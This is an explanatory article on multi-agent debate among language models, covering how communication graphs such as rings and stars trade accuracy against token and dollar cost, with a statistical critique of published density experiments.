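# Accuracy and token cost of sparse communication in debates among language models

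## How does a debate among language models work, and what is its communication graph?

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers from a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Several instances of the model, called agents, answer the same question separately. Each then reads answers from other agents and writes a new one, and after a few rounds a majority vote decides the final answer. The method relies on differences between the agents. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so two instances of the same model can solve a problem in different ways and make different mistakes.

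The software that runs the debate pastes each peer answer into the prompt of the agent that will read it, and providers charge for prompts by the token. In the first debates, every agent read every other agent's answer, which meant six pasted answers per round with three agents and thirty with six. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) systematically studied leaving some of these answers out in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, and later researchers have tried many other arrangements of who reads whom.

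### The protocol

Li and colleagues divide a debate into three steps. In round 1, each agent receives only the question and writes a solution. From round 2 onwards, each agent receives the answers that certain peers wrote in the previous round and uses them to criticise or refine its own. This step can repeat for several rounds. If the agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote over their last answers determines the final answer.

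All agents revise their answers at the same time, so in round 3 each agent works from the round 2 answers without seeing its peers' new ones. In other designs, the agents speak in turn, or a separate judge model makes the final decision. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs, of which 47.0% use simultaneous revision and 42.4% use turn-taking. Of the 97 designs that specify how the debate reaches its final answer, 46.4% use a majority vote.

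A vote is different from a consensus, although the literature often blurs the two. Li and colleagues call their third step "reaching consensus", but the vote matters only when the agents have failed to agree. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, uses "consensus" only when nobody disagrees with the proposed solution. Agents that reach consensus in this stricter sense all give the same answer, which may be right or wrong.

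The protocol comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2023), in which all the agents read one another's answers. Du and colleagues claimed that debate improves mathematical and strategic reasoning and makes factual statements more accurate. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 77% for a single agent to 85%. A majority vote among agents that had not debated scored 81%, so about half of the gain came from voting over several answers and the rest from the agents reading one another's answers. Du and colleagues also acknowledged that the agents can agree on a wrong answer.

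### The communication graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points with links between some of them. In the communication graph of a debate the points are the agents, and a link between two agents means that each reads the other's answer from the previous round. The number of peers whose answers an agent reads is its degree. Li and colleagues measure how many of the possible links a graph contains by its density,

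D = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)),

where |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of links. Six agents can form at most 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 links, and a graph with all fifteen has density 1.

In a ring, each agent reads its two neighbours on a circle. Six agents have six links, so D = 2 × 6 / (6 × 5) = 12/30 = 2/5. In a star, one agent (the hub) reads all the others, and they read only the hub. Six agents have five links, so D = 10/30 = 1/3. The star is sparser, but its links are unevenly spread. The hub has degree 5 and each other agent has degree 1, while every agent in the ring has degree 2.

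Density also leaves out how far apart the agents are. A graph's diameter is the number of links a message must cross between the two agents farthest apart. An answer crosses one link per round of revision, starting in round 2. In a six-agent ring, information from the opposite agent, three links away, therefore arrives in round 4, after two other agents have rewritten it. In a star, information from any agent reaches all the others by round 3, through the hub. The table gives the figures for six agents in the arrangements with a fixed shape.

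| Graph | Who reads whom | Links | Density | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every agent reads every other agent. | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | Each agent reads its two neighbours on a circle. | 6 | 2/5 | 3 |
| Star | One hub reads all the others, and they read only the hub. | 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Chain | The agents stand in a line, and each reads those next to it. | 5 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Tree | Links branch out from a root, with exactly one path between any two agents. | 5 | 1/3 | 2 to 5 |

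The star and the chain are both trees. With the same number of agents, they have the same density, but the star has the smallest diameter of any tree and the chain has the largest. This is a reason to be wary of any result that depends on density alone.

Other graphs have no fixed shape. In a random graph, chance decides which peers each agent reads. In the version Li and colleagues tried, an agent sees each peer's answer with probability D. At D = 2/5, an agent in a group of six reads two answers on average, but about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power) it reads none. A small-world graph is a ring-like graph with a few long-distance links added or substituted, so that some agents on opposite sides read each other directly. In a pruned graph, links judged unhelpful by a rule or a learned score have been removed, and the pruning is sometimes redone every round. Some designs split the agents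 into groups that debate internally and exchange only summaries or selected answers with other groups.

Links can also run one way. Motger and colleagues define the chain and the ring like this, so each agent reads only its predecessor. A one-way ring of six agents uses 6 of the 30 possible one-way links, a density of 1/5, which is half that of the ring in the table. Two papers that report on a "ring" may therefore have tested different graphs.

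Most designs keep the fully connected graph that Du and colleagues used. Motger and colleagues count 72.2% of the 151 designs as fully connected. This figure somewhat overstates the preference for full connection because it includes debates between two agents, where no other connected graph is possible. The links stay the same throughout the debate in 88.7% of the designs.

### One question on two graphs

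In an invented example, six agents numbered around a circle debate this question: "Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives 8 pens to her sister and shares the rest equally among 4 friends. How many pens does each friend get?" The correct answer is 7, since 36 − 8 = 28 and 28 ÷ 4 = 7.

Round 1 is the same on both graphs. Each agent's prompt contains the question, a request to explain the reasoning and an instruction to end with a single number. Suppose agents 1 and 2 overlook the pens for the sister and write 9, while agents 3 to 6 write 7.

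The graphs begin to differ in round 2. The table shows what agent 1 receives in that round, based on the template that Li and colleagues use for arithmetic problems.

| Part of agent 1's prompt in round 2 | Fully connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| A line announcing solutions from other agents | Present | Present |
| Agent 2's answer | "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 ÷ 4 = 9. Answer: 9" | The same text |
| Agent 3's answer | "36 pens less 8 is 28, and 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7" | Absent |
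| Agent 4's answer | "12 + 12 + 12 − 8 = 28. A quarter of that is 7. Answer: 7" | Absent |
| Agent 5's answer | "After the gift 28 pens remain, 7 per friend. Answer: 7" | Absent |
| Agent 6's answer | "3 × 12 − 8 = 28, and 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Answer: 7" | The same text |
| A request to answer with the help of these solutions, the question again, and the required format | Present | Present |

The template labels every peer answer "One agent solution", so agent 1 cannot tell who wrote which. It has no slot for agent 1's own earlier answer. Li and colleagues' templates for other tasks include an instruction for the agent to look again at its own solution, which works only if the earlier exchange stays in the conversation. In this example, the earlier exchange is also assumed to stay there.

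How agent 1 uses what it reads depends on the model, but we can simplify by assuming that every agent adopts the most common answer among its own and those it reads. On the fully connected graph, each agent sees all six answers, four of which are 7, so all six agents write 7 and reach a correct consensus. On the ring, agent 1 sees its own 9, a 9 from agent 2 and a 7 from agent 6, so it stays with 9. Agent 2 also stays with 9, because it sees a 9 from agent 1 and a 7 from agent 3. The other four agents keep 7, so the vote still gives 7, by four to two, but there is no consensus.

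If four agents instead begin with 9 and only agents 1 and 2 begin with 7, the same rule leads the agents in the fully connected graph to agree on the wrong answer. On the ring the vote is also wrong, but two agents still hold the right answer and could pass it on in a later round. In both cases, more links made the agents agree faster but did not affect whether the vote was correct.

Real agents read their peers' reasoning as well as the final number, so an agent that notices the missing pens can abandon 9 even when most of its peers wrote it. Li and colleagues describe four common reactions to peer answers: learning from a peer's reasoning, correcting a peer's mistake, weighing conflicting solutions against each other, and adopting a wrong answer. They nickname the agents that adopt a wrong answer "the Gullible".

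### Self-consistency: a vote with no links

If the designer removes every link (D = 0) and stops after round 1, the debate reduces to self-consistency, a method that predates debate among language models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many independent solutions from one model, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer.

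Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. Where this holds, agreement among independent samples is evidence of correctness. But when a question has one tempting mistake, as with Mara's pens, many samples can agree on the same wrong answer. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Both self-consistency and a debate that ends in a majority vote need answers that a program can compare and count, such as numbers or option letters.

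Self-consistency is also the natural baseline for any debate. An agent in a debate can benefit from its peers' reasoning, but its answer is then no longer independent of theirs, so a majority among such answers is weaker evidence than the same majority among separate samples.

### The benchmarks

Experimenters measure accuracy on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Eight of them matter for the experiments on communication graphs.

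- GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, contains 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects. Li and colleagues report results on "MATH" but use only a sub-task called "algebra linear 1d composed", a name that matches none of the seven.
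- MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, which *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes as increasingly too easy for the best models.
- MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with over 12,000 questions in 14 fields and ten answer options instead of four. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) also reports that rewording the prompt shifts scores by about 2% on the new test, against 4 to 5% on the old one, a useful scale for judging small differences between graphs.
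- GPQA-Diamond is a stricter selection from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. On the full set, skilled and motivated non-experts reach 34%, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).
- ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science.
- ScienceQA also consists of multiple-choice science questions, many of them with a picture.
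- MathVista combines mathematical problems with images such as charts and diagrams, so it requires a model that can process both.

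## How many tokens does removing links save?

Removing links reduces tokens by a smaller percentage than it reduces links. An agent on a sparse graph reads fewer peer answers, but it still reads the question and writes an answer in every round. Replacing a fully connected graph of six agents with a ring removes 60% of the links. In the example below, this cuts input tokens by 43% and total tokens by 36%. If the agents also write long reasoning that their peers never read, the saving in total tokens falls to about 9%.

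### Deriving the cost

In each round, a group of n agents reads n(n − 1) peer answers on a fully connected graph, 2n on a ring, and 2(n − 1) on a star, where the hub reads half of them. With six agents, the totals are 30, 12 and 10.

To turn this into tokens, let q be the length of the prompt without any peer answers (the question and the instructions), a the length of an answer, k the agent's degree and R the number of rounds. In round 1 the agent reads q tokens. In each of the R − 1 later rounds it reads q tokens plus k answers of a tokens each. Over the whole debate, one agent's input is therefore

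Rq + (R − 1)ka.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use the same sum for one round of a fully connected debate.

The formula assumes that an agent reads only its peers' latest answers, not its own previous answer or anything from earlier rounds.

Suppose six agents debate for four rounds, with a prompt of 150 tokens and answers of 100 tokens. These values are invented but suit short arithmetic problems. On the fully connected graph, one agent's input is 4 × 150 + 3 × 5 × 100 = 2,100 tokens. On the ring, it is 4 × 150 + 3 × 2 × 100 = 1,200 tokens, a saving of 900 tokens, or 43%.

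Removing 60% of the links saves 43% of the input tokens, because 600 of the 2,100 tokens are the question and instructions, which every agent reads on any graph. In general, the saving equals the share of links removed multiplied by peer answers' share of the input tokens. Here that share is 1,500 of 2,100, or 71%, and 60% of 71% is 43%. Li and colleagues measured input savings of 41.5% and 43.6% for the same change of graph on two benchmarks, so the invented values are realistic.

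The star saves slightly more than the ring. Its agents read 6,600 tokens in total, against 7,200 on the ring and 12,600 on the fully connected graph. The hub reads 2,100 of those tokens, as many as each agent on the fully connected graph, while every other agent reads only 900.

### Adding output and reasoning

Removing links reduces how much agents read but doesn't directly change how much they write. In the example, each agent writes four 100-token answers on either graph. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also write out long reasoning before each answer. The table adds these outputs for one agent, assuming 2,000 reasoning tokens per turn.

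| Tokens counted, per agent | Fully connected | Ring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 2,100 | 1,200 | 43% |
| Input and written answers | 2,500 | 1,600 | 36% |
| Input, written answers and reasoning | 10,500 | 9,600 | 9% |

The ring saves the same 900 tokens in every row. The percentage falls because the total grows, first by 400 tokens of answers and then by 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

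The saving is 9% only if the agents share their answers but not their reasoning. If the software also pastes each agent's reasoning into its peers' prompts, a is 2,100 tokens instead of 100. Each agent then uses 40,500 input and output tokens on the fully connected graph and 21,600 on the ring, a saving of 47%.

### What makes the saving larger or smaller

A ring saves more tokens as the number of agents grows, because each new agent gives the others more to read on a fully connected graph but not on a ring. The next table changes only the number of agents in the example.

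| Agents | Input per agent, fully connected | Input per agent, ring | Saving, input only | Saving, input and answers | Saving, with private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 43% | 36% | 9% |
| 10 | 3,300 | 1,200 | 64% | 57% | 18% |
| 20 | 6,300 | 1,200 | 81% | 76% | 35% |

A ring of three agents saves no tokens, because it is already fully connected. The large savings with many agents come partly from the ring becoming sparser as it grows. A ring of twenty agents has a density of 2/19. If a designer keeps the density at 2/5 instead, the saving can approach but not exceed 60%.

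Long questions, by contrast, reduce the percentage saved. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens instead of 150, an agent in the group of six reads 5,500 tokens on the fully connected graph and 4,600 on the ring, so the input saving drops from 43% to 16%.

Images have the same effect as long questions. Li and colleagues ran debates on MathVista, where each image used at least 225 of GPT-4o's input tokens. Cutting the density from 1 to 2/5 saved 40.6% of the input tokens excluding images, but 33.1% including them. Images therefore made up about 18% of the input on the fully connected graph.

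Removing links saves a larger share of input tokens when answers are longer, if peers read them in full. In the six-agent example, the ring saves 55% of input tokens when each answer is 400 tokens long.

The saving also depends on whether each agent receives its own previous answer. In the standard debate described in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026), each agent receives all the answers from the previous round, including its own. In the example, this adds 300 tokens per agent on both graphs and reduces the input saving to 38%.

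If the software instead resends the whole conversation in every round, as the example with Mara's pens assumed, the input is 5,100 tokens on the fully connected graph and 3,300 on the ring. The ring then saves twice as many tokens, but only 35% of the input, because the agent also rereads old questions and its own old answers. With this design, input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) illustrates this growth with a GSM8K debate in which three agents accumulated 59,500 tokens over five rounds.

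### Which tokens do researchers count?

Published token figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Li and colleagues count only input tokens, which gives the largest percentage saving for a sparse graph. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) limits every method to 960 generated tokens per question and does not count prompts. By that measure, a sparser graph would save tokens only if it made the agents write less.

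Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, also define cost by generated tokens, weighted by a price for each agent. Their formula leaves out the tokens agents read, which are what make a large, fully connected debate expensive. They show that the number of peer answers pasted into prompts grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of agents.

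### Measurements from 2026

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports average total tokens per question across six benchmarks, presumably input plus output. With Llama-3.1-70B, a standard debate used 7,413 tokens, self-consistency 1,792 and a single answer 580. With Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 6,111, 1,376 and 483. Neither model is a reasoning model.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models, including some reasoning models. They compared fully connected debates among three agents over three rounds with votes among nine independent answers, so both methods produced nine answers per question. The debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes but used 3.4 times as many in total, counting both input and output. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to agents rereading their peers' transcripts.

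These ratios allow a rough estimate of how much a sparse graph could save. The debaters wrote about as much as the independent agents and read the question as often, so about 2.4 of the 3.4 units, or 70%, must be text that agents reread. If a larger debate had the same mix, removing 60% of the links would save at most 42% of all tokens, far more than the 9% in the example with private reasoning. But the 42% is based on an average over the whole pool, which includes many models that do not write long reasoning, and it counts any rereading of an agent's own answers as if sparser links could remove it. The experiment also does not measure the saving directly, because it used three agents, and a ring of three already links every pair.

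The same experiments showed that long prompts can lower accuracy as well as raise costs. A model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can handle at once, has to hold both the prompt and the new answer. Five of the reasoning models ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the growing transcripts left no room for a reply. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers on three tasks were empty, and the scoring program marked them wrong. On GPQA, the same model scored 24% with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with one of 131,000.

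Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the context window must be at least the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token limit per turn. On a sparse graph, an agent would need room only for its own turns and those of the peers it reads. In a ring of seven, where each agent reads its two neighbors, the window would need to hold three agents' turns instead of seven.

Nguyen and colleagues study this competition for space using a fixed window that must hold both what an agent reads and its reasoning. Suppose the window in the six-agent example is 1,200 tokens. From round 2 onwards, an agent on the fully connected graph reads 650 tokens and has 550 left to reason and answer, while an agent on the ring reads 350 and has 850 left. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single agent's accuracy is near zero when it has fewer tokens than a solution needs, rises sharply around that length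 and then levels off. The ring's 300 extra tokens could therefore determine whether an agent finishes its solution, or make no difference if the window is large. They varied the number of agents rather than the links, so applying their results to rings is an extrapolation.

### From tokens to money

Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so cutting input reduces the total cost by a smaller percentage than it reduces the total number of tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its flagship model GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a ratio of five. The ratio is the same for OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, for Anthropic's current Claude models.

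At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the six-agent example without reasoning costs 24.6 cents per question on the fully connected graph and 19.2 cents on the ring. The ring uses 36% fewer tokens but costs 22% less. With 2,000 private reasoning tokens per turn, charged as output, the costs rise to $2.65 and $2.59, and the ring saves only 2%.

The ratio of output price to input price also differs between models. It is three for GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight for GPT-5, so the same debate without reasoning would save 27% on the first and 17% on the second. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best group size for a given budget increases when input is cheaper relative to output.

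Prompt caching complicates the comparison further. A provider can store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. On GPT-6 Astra and most Claude models, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times the normal input price. Anthropic charges less for reuse on its newest models, down to 0.025 times the input price on Claude Fable 5.2.

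Caching can make a fully connected graph cheaper to read than a ring. Suppose every agent reads all six answers, including its own, in the same order. The six prompts in a round are then identical, at 750 tokens each. The provider processes the text once and reuses it five times, so the group pays the equivalent of about 1,300 full-price tokens instead of 4,500. On a ring, each agent reads a different set of three answers, so most of the text differs between prompts. Without caching, the ring's six 450-token prompts are billed as 2,700 full-price tokens, about twice as much as the cached prompts on the fully connected graph.

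This calculation is a best case for caching. Prompts this short may fall below the provider's minimum length for caching, and six calls sent at once may all arrive before the text is cached. The advantage also disappears if each agent's prompt omits that agent's own answer. Two prompts then match only up to the first answer that one of them omits, so the provider can reuse at most 10 of the 30 pasted answers. The fully connected graph then costs more to read than the ring again.

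A sparse graph can regain its advantage when prompts are very long. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If six agents pass on transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, prompts exceed that limit on the fully connected graph but stay at about 40,000 tokens on the ring. The ring then reduces the input tokens of a later round by 60% and their cost by 92%.

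### Waiting time

Removing links cuts running time by a smaller proportion than it cuts tokens. A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. Taking three short answers out of a prompt therefore saves little time, especially if the agent then writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The agents within a round can also work in parallel, so a round takes as long as its slowest agent, however many there are. The rounds must run one after another because each needs the answers from the one before. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote among independent answers but took only 1.6 times as long.

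A debate can also be made cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, without changing the number of tokens. Both providers halve their prices for batch jobs, which run without an immediate reply. The discount applies equally to input and output, so a ring saves the same percentage as before. But a debate needs a separate batch for every round, and each has to finish before the next can start. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for some models that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. For Claude Fable 5.2, it costs twice the normal price.

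Dropping a round saves the tokens used for that round's question, peer answers and output, and it also shortens the wait. An extra round adds to both, so a sparse graph that needs more rounds to reach the right answer can use up the tokens saved by removing links.

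## What did the first controlled test of density find?

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that six copies of GPT-3.5 solved about as many problems when connected in a ring as when fully connected, and the ring used over 40% fewer input tokens. Accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily as they removed links. But each of these tests had only 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points in accuracy. Later comparisons with other models also found similar accuracy on average, but larger gains and losses on individual tasks.

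### The experiment

Li and colleagues compared four graphs of six agents. Within each graph, every agent has the same degree: 5, 4, 3 or 2. This gives densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, from the fully connected graph down to the ring. Mathematicians call such graphs regular. They have no hub, so no agent is better placed than another. (The one uneven graph in the paper, a star, appears only in a separate test with a mixture of two models.)

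Each debate lasted five rounds, which gave every agent on the ring time to receive information from all the others, at least indirectly.

Li and colleagues used copies of GPT-3.5 as the agents for the text problems and copies of GPT-4o for MathVista, where the questions include images. They chose the weaker model for the text problems because GPT-4 cost about ten times as much. For each test, they drew 100 questions at random. They used only questions with a free-form answer from MathVista and only the subtask on linear equations in one unknown from MATH.

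To reduce random variation, they also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to 0.25 for the text problems. They generated the round 1 answers once and reused them on every graph, because most of the variation between runs came from those first answers. Any difference between two graphs must then arise in round 2 or later.

The baseline was self-consistency with six samples, one from each agent. The savings include only input tokens, although Li and colleagues in one place describe the MathVista saving as a share of "the total number of tokens used".

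### Accuracy on the reasoning tests

The table gives the accuracy in percent and the input tokens saved relative to the fully connected graph. The MathVista savings include the images.

| Density | MATH subtask | Saving | GSM8K | Saving | MathVista | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully connected) | 64.0 ± 1.4 | – | 84.5 ± 1.5 | – | 58.2 ± 1.5 | – |
| 4/5 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 14.6% | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 12.7% | 57.8 ± 1.9 | 9.1% |
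| 3/5 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 29.2% | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 29.1% | 55.4 ± 0.9 | 20.0% |
| 2/5 (ring) | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 41.5% | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 43.6% | 59.4 ± 0.6 | 33.1% |
| Self-consistency | 60.0 | – | 80.0 | – | 53.0 | – |

The token savings grow each time density falls, but accuracy doesn't steadily rise or fall. Each of the three sparser graphs has the highest score on one test. The graph with density 3/5 scores highest on GSM8K and lowest on the other two. Averaged over the three tests, all four graphs score between 68.3% and 70.0%.

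Every debate scored 2.4 to 7.5 points higher than self-consistency, but self-consistency, a vote among six independent answers, uses far fewer tokens than a five-round debate.

### Variations on the experiment

Li and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with four agents, each reading three peers in the fully connected graph or two in a ring with a density of 2/3. The ring scored 82.7% and the fully connected graph 81.7%, and the ring used 25.6% fewer input tokens. Self-consistency with four agents scored 81.0%, so both debates gained less over self-consistency than the six-agent debates did.

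In another variant on GSM8K, each of six agents saw a random selection of its peers' answers. Accuracy was 84.5% at density 4/5, 83.5% at 3/5 and 84.0% at 2/5, with token savings of 14.3%, 29.6% and 47.1%. The fixed graph with density 3/5 had scored 86.5%, three points more than random links at the same density. That difference may be due to the arrangement of the links, or it may be noise.

A repeat of the MathVista test suggests that the low score at density 3/5 was noise. The repeat used the same model and four graphs but lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25. Density 3/5 scored lowest in the original test, at 55.4%. In the repeat it scored 57.4%, the same as density 4/5 and 0.4 points below the fully connected graph.

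Two further tests used tasks from the original debate experiments by Du and colleagues. From highest density to lowest, accuracy on arithmetic expressions was 90.0%, 88.7%, 88.0% and 90.7%. The chess move task was measured by pawn score, not percentage of correct answers, and the scores in the same order were 56.5, 56.6, 55.5 and 56.6.

The last group of tests had no objectively correct answers. The agents read two dialogues with an AI assistant and chose the more helpful or the less harmful one, so Li and colleagues measured how often their choice matched a human rater's. Companies can use such labels to train models. GPT-3.5 labelled 100 pairs per test, and Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, labelled 500. Agents connected in a ring agreed with the human raters 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points more often than fully connected agents and used 50% to 54% fewer input tokens.

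The next table compares the ring with the fully connected graph in every test of a single model.

| Test | Model | Fully connected | Ring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subtask | GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K, six agents | GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, four agents | GPT-3.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | +1.0 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | +0.7 |
| Chess moves (pawn score) | GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 56.6 | +0.1 |
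| MathVista, temperature 1 | GPT-4o | 58.2 | 59.4 | +1.2 |
| MathVista, temperature 0.25 | GPT-4o | 57.8 | 59.0 | +1.2 |
| Helpfulness labels | GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | +0.5 |
| Helpfulness labels | Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 66.6 | +1.1 |
| Harmlessness labels | GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | +1.0 |
| Harmlessness labels | Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.7 | +1.0 |

### How much can 100 questions show?

A score on a random sample of questions differs by chance from the score on all the questions of that kind. The usual measure of this error is the standard error,

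SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For the fully connected graph on the MATH subtask, it is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors in 95% of such samples, so a score of 64% is compatible with anything from about 55% to 73%. The standard error is 4.9 points for MathVista and 3.6 for GSM8K.

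The ± figures in the first table are much smaller, at 0.5 to 2.3 points, because they leave out the chance variation from drawing a particular set of 100 questions. Li and colleagues do not define the figures, but a score of 67.5% or 58.2% on 100 questions can only be an average over several runs or rounds, so they presumably describe the variation among those.

Comparing two graphs is more precise than this suggests, since both start from the same questions and the same first answers. Only questions that the agents answer correctly on one graph but not the other contribute to the error. If the agents are right only on the ring for b questions and only on the fully connected graph for c questions, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

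Li and colleagues do not report b and c, but invented counts can show how large the error might be. The ring's two-point advantage on the MATH subtask could come from six questions that only the ring got right and four that only the other graph got right. The standard error of the difference would then be √10/100, or 3.2 points, and the 95% range would run from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. On GSM8K, where the two graphs tied, five such questions for each graph would give a range of about 6 points in either direction. If each graph had been tested on separate questions, the range on the MATH subtask would be about 13 points in either direction. Reusing the first answers may therefore have removed much of the error, but the sample was still 100 questions.

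Averaging over repeated runs also helps by reducing the effect of randomness in how the agents revise their answers, so the true ranges may be somewhat narrower than in this example. But it can't show how the graphs would compare on questions outside the sample.

Reusing the first answers also limits how far the results generalize. The description suggests that the repeated runs all started from a single set of first answers. If so, the results hold only for that set, and a different graph might do best on another set with a few more wrong majorities in round 1.

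If the results differ between graphs on 10% of questions, an experimenter needs about 960 questions to measure the difference in accuracy to within 2 percentage points, and about 3,800 to measure it to within 1 point.

### What can "comparable accuracy" mean?

Li and colleagues conclude that sparse graphs give "comparable or superior performance". They point out that at least one sparse graph outperformed the fully connected one in every preference-labelling test. This is weak evidence, because each test compared three sparse graphs with only one fully connected graph. If density had no effect and there were no ties, a sparse graph would still come first in three tests out of four on average.

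The ring's results are stronger evidence because the ring is a single graph, not the best of three. It scored higher than the fully connected graph in ten of the eleven comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons are not independent, since two use MathVista, two use GSM8K, and the labelling tests draw on a single dataset. Ten wins out of ten are therefore weaker evidence than ten heads in ten coin tosses, which would happen about once in a thousand times. Still, if the ring lowered these models' scores by several points, it would probably have done worse than the fully connected graph in a few of the eleven comparisons.

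The eleven differences average 0.9 points. "Comparable" can therefore reasonably mean that these models had no large loss of accuracy on these tasks, but the result doesn't establish that the two graphs are equally accurate. To show that, an experimenter would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then test enough questions to rule out a larger one.

Whether a drop in accuracy is negligible depends on how much the debate gains. The fully connected debates beat self-consistency by 4.0 points on the MATH subtask, 4.5 on GSM8K and 5.2 on MathVista. A sparse graph that scored three points lower would lose most of that gain, and a test with 100 questions could easily fail to detect the drop.

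The claim of "superior" performance has less support, because a one-point advantage is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the tests and no intermediate density consistently did better than its neighbours. Even so, in their 2026 survey, Motger and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that less connectivity "can retain or even improve performance", without mentioning the sample sizes.

The experiment also cannot isolate density from other properties of the graphs. Every graph has six agents, so lowering the density from 1 to 2/5 also reduces the number of answers each agent reads from five to two and increases the diameter from one link to three. A ring of twenty agents should behave like a ring of six if the number of answers matters, but it may do worse if the diameter matters, because an answer needs ten revisions to reach the opposite side.

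Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of why sparse graphs work and no method for finding the best graph. They suggest that agents are misled less when they see fewer wrong answers from peers, and that sparse debates take longer to reach consensus.

### Later comparisons

At least three papers since 2025 compare a fully connected graph with a sparser one, but none repeats the original design of six agents with shared first answers.

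The most detailed results come from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which used five agents and a sparse graph based on Li and colleagues' design. If that graph is the ring, its density is 1/2. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and open. The table gives accuracy in percent after round 3, the second round of revision.

| Test | Questions | Qwen, fully connected | Qwen, sparse | Llama, fully connected | Llama, sparse |
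|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 272 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 126 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 300 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 300 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| Preference labels | 300 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
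| All questions together | 1,698 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 70.3 |

The last row pools the questions from all seven tests. The sparse graph scores 0.7 points lower with Qwen and 0.9 points higher with Llama. The standard error of each difference is about 1.5 points, even before accounting for both graphs being tested on the same questions. After five rounds of revision, the pooled differences are below half a point. For these two models and this mixture of questions, the sparse graph is therefore unlikely to lose more than about four points, a tighter limit than any of the original tests could give.

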